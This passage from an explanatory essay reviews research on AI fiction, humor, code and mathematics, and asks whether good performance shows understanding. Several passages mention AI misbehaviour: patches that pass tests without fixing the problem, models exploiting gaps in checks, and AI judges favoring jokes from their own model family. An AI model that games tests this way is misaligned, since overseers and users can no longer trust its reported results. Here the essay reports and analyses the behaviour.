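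Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into short excerpts. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt. For each author, they trained a separate copy of the model to produce the excerpts from the descriptions. They left the passages that the human writers had imitated out of the training data.

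They report the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that readers preferred the human excerpt. For example, general readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt as better written about 70 percent of the time. The odds that they chose the AI excerpt were therefore 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.3, and the odds that they chose the human one were 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 5.4, which matches the reported odds ratio of 5.42. Readers chose the AI excerpt a little more than twice as often as the human one, not five times as often.

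This table gives the odds ratios, with the approximate share of choices that went to AI in parentheses:

| Question and readers | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better written, MFA-trained readers | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Better written, general readers | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Closer to the author's style, MFA-trained readers | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Closer to the author's style, general readers | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

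When the AI was only prompted, the trained readers chose the human excerpt as better written almost three times out of four, while general readers slightly preferred the AI one. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts. If the trained readers favored one another's work because they came from similar programs, the effect was too weak to change the result.

Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs of machine writing. Detection software flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models do not seem to have copied their excerpts from the books. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no passages repeated word for word, and the AI excerpts shared little wording with the real authors' versions.

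The comparison is less favorable to AI than it may seem. The human writers were imitating someone else, which is probably not how they do their best work, and nobody compared the models with the famous authors. The instructions also specified what should happen in the passage, so neither the people nor the models had to invent a story. But the trained readers' low opinion of prompted AI writing applies to models that are now two years old.

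### Complete stories

Sears and Weisberg (2026) used complete short stories in *Bot or not*. In the published version of their first study, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers told half of the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true.

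Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing than the human ones. They also rated a story higher on both counts when they believed a person had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories that the researchers had presented as human.

In two further studies, 905 adults read stories written by humans and by AI and guessed which were which. They did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better than others, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

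Sears and Weisberg had enough readers to be confident that people liked these three AI stories more than these three human ones, but another six stories might have given a different result. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used 100 stories by students and 100 by ChatGPT, and each of their 380 readers read one. Readers found the two sets of stories equally novel and entertaining, but they were less absorbed by the AI stories, which is the opposite of what Sears and Weisberg found. The larger number of stories makes this better evidence about AI stories in general, although a difference between versions of ChatGPT might also explain the disagreement.

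An earlier study had results consistent with those of Appel and colleagues. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), the researcher Haoran Chu says that AI was good at writing consistent, logical text but worse than people at writing engaging stories.

Other results depend on what the judges are looking for. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos had 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing rank the endings of 25 Japanese stories, some written by AI and some by people and AI working together. AI assistance raised the quality of the endings but not their originality. A single overall rating would hide this difference, since an ending can follow neatly from the story and still be familiar to readers.

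### What a label changes

PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a series of experiments in which thousands of people read poems and stories by ChatGPT, some of them believing that a person had written the text. The researchers varied the point of view, the emotional tone and whether the characters were humans, aliens or robots. Like Sears and Weisberg's readers, the participants consistently gave lower ratings when they thought a machine was the author, and none of the changes reliably reduced the penalty.

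In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), 556 people compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with passages by GPT-4. Some judged them blind, some saw the correct labels and some saw false ones. The labels biased readers by 13.7 percentage points toward passages they believed a human had written. AI models acting as judges also favored passages labeled as human.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labeled as either human-written or AI-generated. People who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent just as much time reading it and would pay just as much to finish it. The lower ratings may therefore partly reflect people's opinions of AI rather than how much they enjoyed the story.

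Label effects are the main reason to run these tests blind, but they also point to a weakness of blind ratings. If Bender is right that readers imagine what an author was trying to convey, a reader who thinks a person wrote an obscure sentence may look for a subtle meaning and find one, while one who thinks a machine wrote it may dismiss it as an error. The sentence is the same in both cases, so part of the meaning must come from the reader. Hiding the author's identity makes the comparison fair, because readers can be equally generous to both texts, but a high rating can still partly reflect meaning that readers supplied.

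### Four novelists and a newspaper quiz

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a less formal test on his blog (*So ... is AI writing any good?*, 2025). It used eight stories of about 350 words each, all about a demon. ChatGPT 5 wrote some of them from short prompts, and Lawrence sometimes told it to swear or use certain punctuation so that readers couldn't rely on those clues. Lawrence and three fellow novelists, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, wrote the others. Together the four have sold around 15 million books.

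*The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) describes a test in which readers voted on whether AI had written each of eight stories and rated them. About 3,000 people voted on the first story, and 1,129 rated the last. The voters as a group were right about three stories, wrong about three and almost evenly divided on two. Most recognized Lawrence's story as human, but most also thought Wurts's was by AI. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one of them came first. In a similar test two years earlier, against GPT-4, the human authors had done better overall.

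In the winning story, a tired, anxious narrator meets a demon at a bus stop. The demon offers relief if the narrator will say a certain name aloud. The narrator does so, sleeps well and wakes to news pictures of an empty chair behind the President's desk. The narrator never reveals whose name it was, but most readers can guess. ChatGPT had to write an ending that fit the earlier bargain and leave the connection unstated. Still, bargains with demons that end badly are among the oldest plots, so it had many examples to follow.

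In another of the AI stories, a polite demon asks Mr. Penrose for his copy of *Pride and Prejudice*. Penrose says it is on the shelf by the window, but a few lines later he produces it "by the grace of improbability". One reader complained in the comments that the AI had forgotten where the book was. The phrase may only be a comic flourish. If it is a mistake, the AI failed to keep track of a very simple situation, and a rating out of five stars is a poor way to find such failures.

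Lawrence stresses that this was not a rigorous study and that he and the other authors normally write long novels, which is a different skill from writing very short fiction. *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a blog post about the test, argues that only one of the eight stories, a human one, was competently written, and that most of the rest were atrocious. On that view, the test shows that ChatGPT can beat good novelists at very short fiction, a form they write badly.

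Some readers thought the difference was obvious. *How I tell human and AI flash fiction apart* describes a reader's perfect score and the clues behind it. A person guessing at random has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight stories right, so if 1,129 people guessed, about four would get perfect scores by luck. To show that some readers can tell the difference, researchers would have to test the high scorers on new stories.

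A New York Times quiz in March 2026 attracted far more people. It presented five pairs of short passages and asked which one in each pair read better. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took part and that a small majority, 54 percent, preferred the AI text. The number of participants doesn't make up for the quiz's design. Claude chose the human passages and then wrote its own versions of them, as the blogger mleddy (2026) points out in *AI or Humans?*. The originals included work by Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin, according to Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*. Claude was therefore reworking strong writing, and the human author had already done some of the thinking.

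In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read calls the quiz a "deeply defective experiment". But he doubts that anyone would deny its general conclusion that most people would have trouble identifying well-prompted AI writing and probably think it reads better than human writing. That conclusion seems fair for passages of a few hundred words.

### What readers are choosing

Deena Weisberg has suggested that people like AI writing because it tends to be clearer, more direct and easier to process. Holloway reports in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* that much of the speculation about the results has been similar. Clear writing can be a sign of clear thinking, since people who don't understand a subject often write about it confusingly. It is a weaker sign in a model, because post-training on human rankings has in effect prepared the model for this kind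 of test.

Readers with training in literature seem to want something different from what other readers want. The MFA-trained readers disliked the prompted excerpts, and critics in a 2024 study by Marco and colleagues ranked stories by the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. This may be because trained readers notice a lack of understanding that other readers miss.

The effect of fine-tuning makes this less likely, at least for short passages. Trained readers chose the AI passages about 27 percent of the time before fine-tuning and about 58 percent after it. Chakrabarty and colleagues report a median fine-tuning cost of $81 per author, and they found that gains were no larger for authors with more text to train on. Such brief training could easily teach a model an author's vocabulary and rhythm and stop it from using clichés, but it is much less likely to have taught the model much about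 people or the world. The trained readers' original objections were therefore probably in large part about style. The change in their choices resembles the effect of the persona prompt on GPT-4.5's Turing test score.

In the prompted excerpts, clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the link between AI-detection scores and which excerpt readers chose. After fine-tuning, they accounted for about 1 percent. The use of clichés is not a reliable measure of understanding, because a writer can learn to avoid them while understanding very little.

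Sears and Weisberg's finding that knowledge of fiction didn't help people identify AI stories does not necessarily contradict the MFA-trained readers' strong preferences. Sears and Weisberg's readers rated their own expertise, and most people who consider themselves knowledgeable about fiction have not spent years criticizing other people's drafts. Identifying AI stories is also a different task from choosing which writing is better, since a reader can dislike a story without suspecting that a machine wrote it.

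Readers' preferences are evidence of reliable ability at one task, writing short passages that people enjoy. The passages were new, the judges didn't know who wrote them, and the result held for many authors. A lookup table or a few stock phrases couldn't produce that result. But readers respond largely to the surface of the text, so their choices are weak evidence of how well a model understands what it is describing.

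### Does imitating a voice take understanding?

An author's voice includes more than sentence rhythm and favorite words. *Pride and Prejudice* opens with the claim that everyone knows a rich single man must want a wife. Jane Austen is making fun of neighbors who want rich husbands for their daughters. An imitator could copy the solemn tone and the balanced sentence without noticing the joke.

The difference would become clear in a scene where the same tone could go wrong. In *Sense and Sensibility*, a widow and her daughters lose their home, and Austen aims her irony at the wealthy relatives who talk themselves out of helping. An imitator who had learned only how she constructs sentences might make fun of the widow. To choose the right target, the imitator must also have learned something about what Austen thinks of selfishness and bad luck. A model might learn this as a pattern too, but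 the pattern would be in how people behave and what they deserve. A model that applied it correctly to new situations would have some understanding of the author, in the sense of reliable ability.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment can't separate these two kinds of imitation. In the style task, readers saw the real author's version of the same scene, so they could compare wording and rhythm directly. The instructions also described what happened in the scene, which may have settled much of the author's attitude in advance. The human writers could have relied on the same surface features, since many people can write a good parody of an author whose ideas they have never thought about.

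A more demanding test would use events that the author never wrote about. Readers who knew the author's books well would judge whether each passage showed the author's attitude to its characters. Some passages should imitate the author's sentences well but get the attitude wrong. If readers couldn't tell these from the others, their judgments of the models wouldn't mean much.

### What a whole novel would add

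A novel of 100,000 words is more than 200 times as long as the longest excerpts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. FlowingData, a site about statistics and charts, comments that the passages in the New York Times quiz were too short to require sustained coherence. A writer has little to remember in a few hundred words, but in a novel, a character who left the room before a confession can't act on it ten chapters later, and a clue has to be consistent with a solution revealed 200 pages later.

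There is little evidence about AI novels. Lawrence describes reading an AI-written book that was awful as a whole, although the individual pages weren't terrible, because AI repeats itself and loses track of the plot over longer stretches. That was one book, in 2025 or earlier. AI agents can now keep notes and reread earlier chapters, as novelists do, so newer systems may do much better. Holloway mentions a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. But sales depend on advertising, reputation and how much care the author took, so they can't replace a blind comparison.

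A blind comparison of long works would be hard to run. Lawrence considered using eight novellas of 20,000 words each but didn't think he could get enough people to read them. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that turning raw AI text into a publishable book also takes human steering and editing, and an editor who fixes contradictions removes the evidence that the model made them. Researchers would have to record every change or allow none.

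Even then, readers might love a novel for its prose and forgive a plot that makes no sense, as they sometimes do with human novels. Researchers could learn more by also counting contradictions in the AI and human manuscripts and asking each author to make a revision. For example, if the heroine no longer overhears a confession in chapter 3, every later scene that depends on her knowing about it has to change, and the others should stay as they are. A model that found all those scenes in a long, unpublished novel would show that it can keep track of who knows what, even if readers found its prose dull.

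## Whether AI jokes are funny and whether models get the joke

A joke that doesn't work usually isn't funny at all, whereas a reader can enjoy a page of fiction for its style alone. One of Zangari and Marcuzzo's examples is "I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me". The last words usually mean that the speaker worked something out, but the listener then pictures a ball flying at the speaker's head. Both readings fit, and neither would be funny alone. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1972 theory in which the listener first notices something that doesn't fit and then finds a rule that makes it fit.

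A joke writer has to guess what the listener expects, because the joke fails if the listener sees the second meaning coming or never finds it. Some researchers therefore thought a machine would need full human intelligence to write original jokes. But writing jokes, explaining them and judging which ones people will find funny are different abilities, and models are not equally good at all three.

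### Writing jokes

In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT. Over 90 percent were repeats of the same 25 jokes, according to Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*. A year later, Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz of the University of Southern California gave ChatGPT more specific tasks, such as filling in a blank in a sentence. Raters found its jokes at least as funny as those of ordinary people. The two results are compatible because a model can answer a request for "a joke" with one it has memorized, but it has less to copy when the task is unusual.

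Most later comparisons have found AI and human jokes about equally funny. In *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor* (Joshi, 2025), 174 people rated jokes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and jokes by people. The average ratings were almost identical, although Claude's jokes scored lower when raters knew that AI had written them. In the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor* (Miller, Amir and colleagues, 2026), Lemmens and colleagues compared GPT-4o's celebrity roasts with real ones broadcast on Comedy Central and found no significant difference in blind ratings.

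Ratings measure funniness only indirectly, since comedians want laughs, not high scores. An experiment published in 2025 used live audiences to compare jokes by an AI system called Witscript with jokes by an experienced writer for a late-night television show. Witscript uses a language model to carry out joke-writing procedures that a human expert devised, as Toplyn and Amir (2026) explain in *JEST*. Witscript and the writer produced jokes on the same eight news topics. The writer chose his or her own best joke on each topic, and Witscript's developer chose Witscript's. A comedian who didn't know who had written each joke performed them at a Los Angeles club, to audiences of 35 and 15 people. Each audience heard four jokes by Witscript and four by the writer.

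The experimenters measured how loud the laughter was and how long it lasted. Witscript's jokes got slightly more laughter on average in the first show and less in the second, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only four jokes on each side, even a fairly large difference might not have been significant.

Witscript also got the biggest laugh. The topic was research into turning rocks into food for astronauts, and Witscript's punchline was that this is great news for anyone craving a pebble pie. But in the other show, the human writer's joke about the same research got almost as much laughter (236 to Witscript's 241 on the experimenters' scale), so the topic or the comedian's delivery may have mattered more than who wrote the punchline. The experiment shows that Witscript can write jokes that make an audience laugh, provided an expert supplies the procedures and picks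 the best results.

Average ratings can also hide differences among the funniest examples. In a 2025 study of internet memes by Wu, Weber and Müller, memes made by AI alone were rated higher on average than memes made by people, but people made the funniest ones. This could happen if the AI memes were consistently decent and the human memes varied more, from dull to brilliant.

Sakabe and colleagues found a similar gap in Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny answer to a prompt. When the prompt was a taxi driver who has "awakened", one answer had the driver offer to make the traffic jam "disappear". The researchers took 200 prompts from two websites where people vote on the answers, and gave the same prompts to three models. Japanese speakers then rated the answers from 0 to 4:

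| Answer | Funniness | Relatability | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.62 | 2.63 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.10 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 2.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 1.51 | 2.14 |
| GPT-4.1, told to be serious | 0.98 | 2.02 | 1.37 |
| Popular human answer to a different prompt | 0.68 | 0.73 | 2.38 |

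The last two rows support the idea that a joke needs both surprise and fit. The serious answers made sense but surprised nobody, and the misplaced ones were surprising but didn't fit the prompt.

The models did better than the worst human answers and a little worse than the average ones. Sakabe and colleagues stress the models' low scores for relatability, which they call empathy. Gemini's answers were almost as relatable as average human answers. They trailed the best human answers more on relatability than on any other measure except funniness, but each of those human answers had beaten at least nine others in a vote, while each of Gemini's was a single attempt.

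The largest recent test of joke writing is the MWAHAHA contest, which Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) describe in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*. Thirty-seven teams entered AI systems that wrote jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, or captions for short animations. To make memorized jokes useless, the organizers required each joke to relate to a recent headline or include an unusual pair of words. Online volunteers and paid raters chose the funnier of two systems' jokes, according to MWAHAHA's *Results* page.

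Many teams built elaborate systems. Tikhonov and Ivanov had three models from Anthropic and OpenAI generate associations and write 50 jokes for each task, then used a program trained on human preferences to choose one. Their system came first in English and Chinese. But the organizers' entry, which just gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a short prompt, tied for first in every part of the contest.

The contest is good evidence that an ordinary model can write new jokes without much help. It doesn't show how those jokes compare with people's, because the systems competed only with one another.

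### Explaining jokes

Models can often explain jokes well. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) had eight models explain 600 jokes and counted an explanation as good if it was nearly free of errors and left out at most minor details. GPT-4o did best, but no model was reliable on every type of joke. Nearly all the models did best on puns that use two meanings of one word. Puns on words that merely sound alike were harder, and jokes about particular people and events were the hardest.

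One of those jokes was about the "Tide Pod Challenge" of 2018, in which teenagers dared one another to eat capsules of laundry detergent. The joke was that this new snack market had paid for the brand's expensive Super Bowl advertising. The larger models all recognized the reference. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model, explained instead that teenagers are messy eaters, so the company had sold more detergent. The error came mainly from a lack of knowledge about the challenge. The guess was sensible without that knowledge, and many people would have made the same mistake.

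The jokes were several years old and were probably in the training text, although Loakman and colleagues rarely found explanations of them online. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) graded explanations of cartoon captions against lists of points that experts thought an explanation should include. The best model missed more than 40 percent of the points for the hardest captions. Reasoning models did better than others, even when their extra training had been only in science and mathematics. This suggests explaining a joke uses some of the same abilities as solving a problem, as long as the model knows what the joke refers to.

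A model can explain jokes well and still fail to notice when there isn't one. Zangari and Marcuzzo tested seven models, which averaged over 83 percent accuracy at detecting puns on existing tests, but they report a 50 percent drop on puns they had ruined by replacing a word.

"Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" works as a pun because "dragon" belongs in fairy tales and sounds like "drag on", which completes the sentence. Replacing "dragon" with "wyvern", a kind of dragon, keeps the connection with fairy tales but loses the pun, because "wyvern" doesn't sound like anything that would complete the sentence. A model that classifies the new sentence as a pun has to supply the missing "drag on" itself.

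Five native English speakers examined samples of the models' mistakes. In 66 of 80 wrong answers, GPT-4o gave a word a meaning that the sentence didn't support. In 50, its explanation relied on two words that weren't similar enough to make a pun. Only nine answers gave a word a meaning it doesn't have, so GPT-4o's definitions were usually correct even when they didn't fit the sentence.

One possible cause is that the models repair the pun, as people do when they read past a typing error. Someone who knows the original might call the "wyvern" version a pun, meaning a ruined one, so it would help to know how people answer the same question. Zangari and Marcuzzo also suspect that post-training makes models too likely to agree that a pun is there. But the models correctly rejected more than 80 percent of random sentences, so they weren't labeling everything a pun.

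Another likely cause is that models learn from spelling, and splitting text into tokens can hide how words sound. Thaniserikaran and Harikrishnan, in workshop proceedings edited by Miller and colleagues, report that a system detected sound-based puns better when it was also given pronunciation information. Someone who had learned English entirely from books might have similar trouble with "drag on".

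Newer models still sometimes make such mistakes. GPT-5.1 accepted most of Xu and colleagues' fake sound-alike picture puns when asked only for a yes or no, but rejected most of them when it also had to explain the joke. In a small pilot study with Arabic jokes, three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly misread sarcasm and missed jokes that depend on the contrast between formal and everyday Arabic.

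Models can miss real jokes as well as see ones that aren't there. *Words at Play* (2026) tested models that listen to speech, and most missed many of the real puns. None of these tests included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so they don't show whether those models make the same mistakes. The GPT-5.1 results suggest that a model can have the ability to check a pun but use it only when the question calls for it.

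### Judging which jokes are funny

*Cards Against Humanity* is a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of several cards, many of them rude. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) took 4,947 rounds people had played online and had five models choose from the same ten cards. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, picked the same card as the human player 13 to 18 percent of the time. Random guessing would have matched 10 percent of the time, and picking cards by popularity would have matched 19 percent.

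These scores look poor, but people also disagree about what is funny, and the data couldn't show how often two players would have chosen the same card. Suppose that 30 percent of players would choose card A, and the rest would spread their choices evenly over the other nine. The chance that two players agree is then

0.30² + 9 × (0.70 ÷ 9)² ≈ 0.14

A typical player would match another player's choice 14 percent of the time, and someone who knew to always pick card A would match it 30 percent of the time. If the real choices were spread out like this, the models would be about as good as an ordinary player at guessing a stranger's choice.

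Other results are harder to explain this way. Pairs of models agreed 21 to 45 percent of the time, so they shared preferences that the players didn't. All five chose cards about bodies and gross-out humor more often than people did, and cards about politics less often. When Fettach and colleagues shuffled the cards and asked again, the models made the same choice only 50 to 63 percent of the time. For three of the models, a simple formula predicted more than a third of the choices from the cards' topics and positions, without using the sentence the card was supposed to complete. Whether a card made a good joke in that sentence may often have had little effect on those models' choices.

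People can also favor an option because of its position, as shoppers did when they preferred the stockings on the right. So it would be useful to have human players choose again from shuffled cards.

The Oogiri study also found that people's ratings of how funny an answer was depended most on whether they could relate to it, while the models' ratings depended most on novelty. For a paper in Miller and colleagues' collection, Agrawal and Mamidi had five versions of the model Qwen3 write jokes. An AI judge ranked the versions in exact order of size, with the largest as the funniest, but people found no significant difference overall. The AI judge was also much more affected than people by a joke's length and by whether it came first.

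Toplyn and Amir got a more favorable result for models. They assembled 80 short texts, about a quarter of which weren't meant to be funny, and had professional joke writers rate how funny typical American adults would find them. One of the funniest began with a report that couples who laugh together tend to stay together, and continued, "Unless the laughter is because one of them just fell off the roof." GPT-5.1's ratings agreed well with the experts', scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

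Part of this success may come from distinguishing jokes from ordinary remarks, which is easier than choosing among ten attempts at a joke. GPT-5.1 had also written the unfunny replies. The seven experts disagreed considerably, with average ratings ranging from 0.35 to 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 3. Toplyn and Amir used the three experts whose ratings were spread most evenly, and these three also agreed with one another most. Comparing GPT-5.1 with a group makes sense because they were asking about a typical audience, but predicting a group's rating is easier than predicting what one person will pick.

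The instructions given to a model also affect how well its judgments match people's. When Tikhonov and Ivanov asked a model which of two jokes was better, it agreed with people 32 to 41 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. When a model instead compared the jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay and exaggeration, a formula trained on people's choices predicted 64 to 83 percent of those choices from the comparisons. However, a formula trained on votes from Reddit, an online forum, learned much that was specific to Reddit users' taste, and it did little better than chance with other groups of people.

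*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) also found that no model judged humor reliably by default, and that some favored jokes by models from the same family. When told to analyze how each joke worked before choosing, the models agreed with people on close cases about as well as people agreed with one another. So models can probably predict people's preferences better than their quick answers suggest, but there is a limit to how well anyone can.

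### When the abilities come apart

People can also have one of these abilities without the others. Most people can enjoy jokes they couldn't have written, and many would struggle to explain why they laughed. Toplyn and Amir's experts disagreed with each other, which shows that even people who write jokes for a living have no single standard for judging them.

People rated GPT-4o's roasts about as highly as real ones, but the model accepted most of the sound-alike fake puns in Zangari and Marcuzzo's test. It would be much stranger for a person to write good jokes and be unable to tell when a simple pun had stopped working.

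Part of the explanation may be that writing jokes is more forgiving than checking them. Witscript's developer could discard the jokes that didn't work before the audience heard them. A model that writes jokes by following familiar patterns only has to succeed some of the time, and listeners will often find a second meaning for themselves. To reject ruined puns reliably, a model has to check the meaning of each one. Its training text contains few examples of these, since people seldom write sentences with the form of a pun but no pun.

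For this reason, a good joke is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. The contest jokes show that models can combine unfamiliar words or events in ways people find funny, which a store of old jokes couldn't do. But noticing that a joke has failed and saying what went wrong is better evidence of understanding, in the sense of reliable ability. GPT-5.1's improvement when it had to explain itself is therefore encouraging, although it also missed more of the real puns.

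If a model misjudges what people will find funny, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't get the joke. Someone who has moved to another country may understand every joke in a television comedy and still be surprised by which ones make the locals laugh. Perfect predictions wouldn't show that a model found anything funny either, because it could learn what amuses people without being amused itself.

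## Code and proofs judged by whether they work

Unlike a joke, a program can work whether or not anyone likes it. A computer can also check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language. A model's success at code or proofs is therefore hard to attribute to a lenient judge. The model might still have memorized the answer, exploited a gap in the check or had help from a person.

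Computers usually check code less thoroughly than proofs. Programmers test code by running it on some inputs whose correct results they know. Suppose a function has to recognize leap years, and the tests try 2023, 2024 and 2028. A function that accepts every multiple of four passes all three tests but wrongly accepts 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A proof that the function is right about every year would have to cover 2100 too.

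### What maintainers think of AI code

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study in March 2026 of how much passing the tests shows about the quality of AI-written code. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an AI agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix it. A program then tests the patch.

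Patches to real projects must meet a higher standard, because a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, has to accept them. METR paid four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

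The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human patches. Their judgments evidently vary, so METR measured the models against 68 percent rather than 100. If the maintainers approved 34 percent of a model's patches, the model would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. A good programmer who was new to the project could make the same mistakes and still understand the problem. They rejected other patches because they broke something else in the software, or passed the tests without fixing the problem. These failures are better evidence that a model didn't understand what the code was supposed to do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers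 also found that more of its passing patches didn't work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the problems. The human patches also had an advantage because developers could revise them before the projects accepted them, usually after comments from a maintainer, whereas each agent had one attempt.

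A memorized patch could pass both the tests and the review. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. METR's maintainers had reviewed failing patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of those problems, but OpenAI may have audited a different selection.

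Newer benchmarks build the maintainers' standards into the grading. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark whose tasks maintainers chose by hand from series of related changes and from requests in ordinary language. A model is less likely to have seen a ready-made answer to such a task than to a problem taken from a single public patch. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's criteria, including whether the patch breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports 81 percent fewer grading errors than on other leading benchmarks.

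Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on it, the best result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The tasks and grading differ from those in METR's study, so the score doesn't show whether models have improved since then. A good score on FrontierCode is stronger evidence of reliable ability than a good score on tests alone, although a list of criteria can cover only the mistakes its author expected.

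### Code in use

Companies learn more about their code by using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later undid didn't rise. If the extra code had been mostly plausible nonsense, the company would probably have had to undo a larger share.

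The number of changes is a poor measure of useful work, though, since a developer told to produce more can split one change into two. The company could undo only the mistakes someone noticed. Because developers chose the tasks, directed the AI and reviewed the code, the study measures what people and models can do together.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. These figures are weak evidence of whether the models understood the code, because somebody still has to decide what to build and prepare it for release, and people may not want more software even if it works.

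### Answers nobody could have copied

In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president for science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken the answers from the internet. The answers are therefore not evidence that GPT-5 could have found them itself.

If nobody has proved a statement before, a model can't have memorized the proof. In 2026 an OpenAI model settled a question Erdős posed about eighty years earlier. The mathematician Noga Alon called the result a "spectacular solution", according to The Washington Post. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model had no human input and no special training for mathematics.

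People can also create new problems for this purpose. For a challenge called First Proof, mathematicians gave AI systems ten lemmas, or minor theorems, like those in their own work, and kept the solutions secret until the end. According to Scientific American, AI systems produced confident answers. The proofs still had to be correct, however, and the results in early 2026 were mixed.

OpenAI's largest release, on October 6, 2026, consisted of 722 manuscripts containing 377 results on open problems. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent of them, a remarkable rate for problems that mathematicians had left open. Earlier announcements were harder to interpret. When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it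 had tried without success.

People seem to have given the model little help in finding these results, since it usually received a single prompt. They did more for the August results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

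About 45 percent of the October manuscripts came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after their release, Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Lean would catch a wrong sign in the steps of a proof, but it can't check whether the theorem as stated is the one the mathematician intended. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes running checks on all the Lean proofs in the release without understanding any of them, so checking a proof this way evidently takes very little mathematical understanding.

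### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It is about how closely the prime numbers follow a smooth average pattern. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, for example, and a standard formula estimates about 78,627, which is too high by 129. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x and Li(x) for the estimate. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant C and every x from 2 upward,

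|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C × √x × ln x

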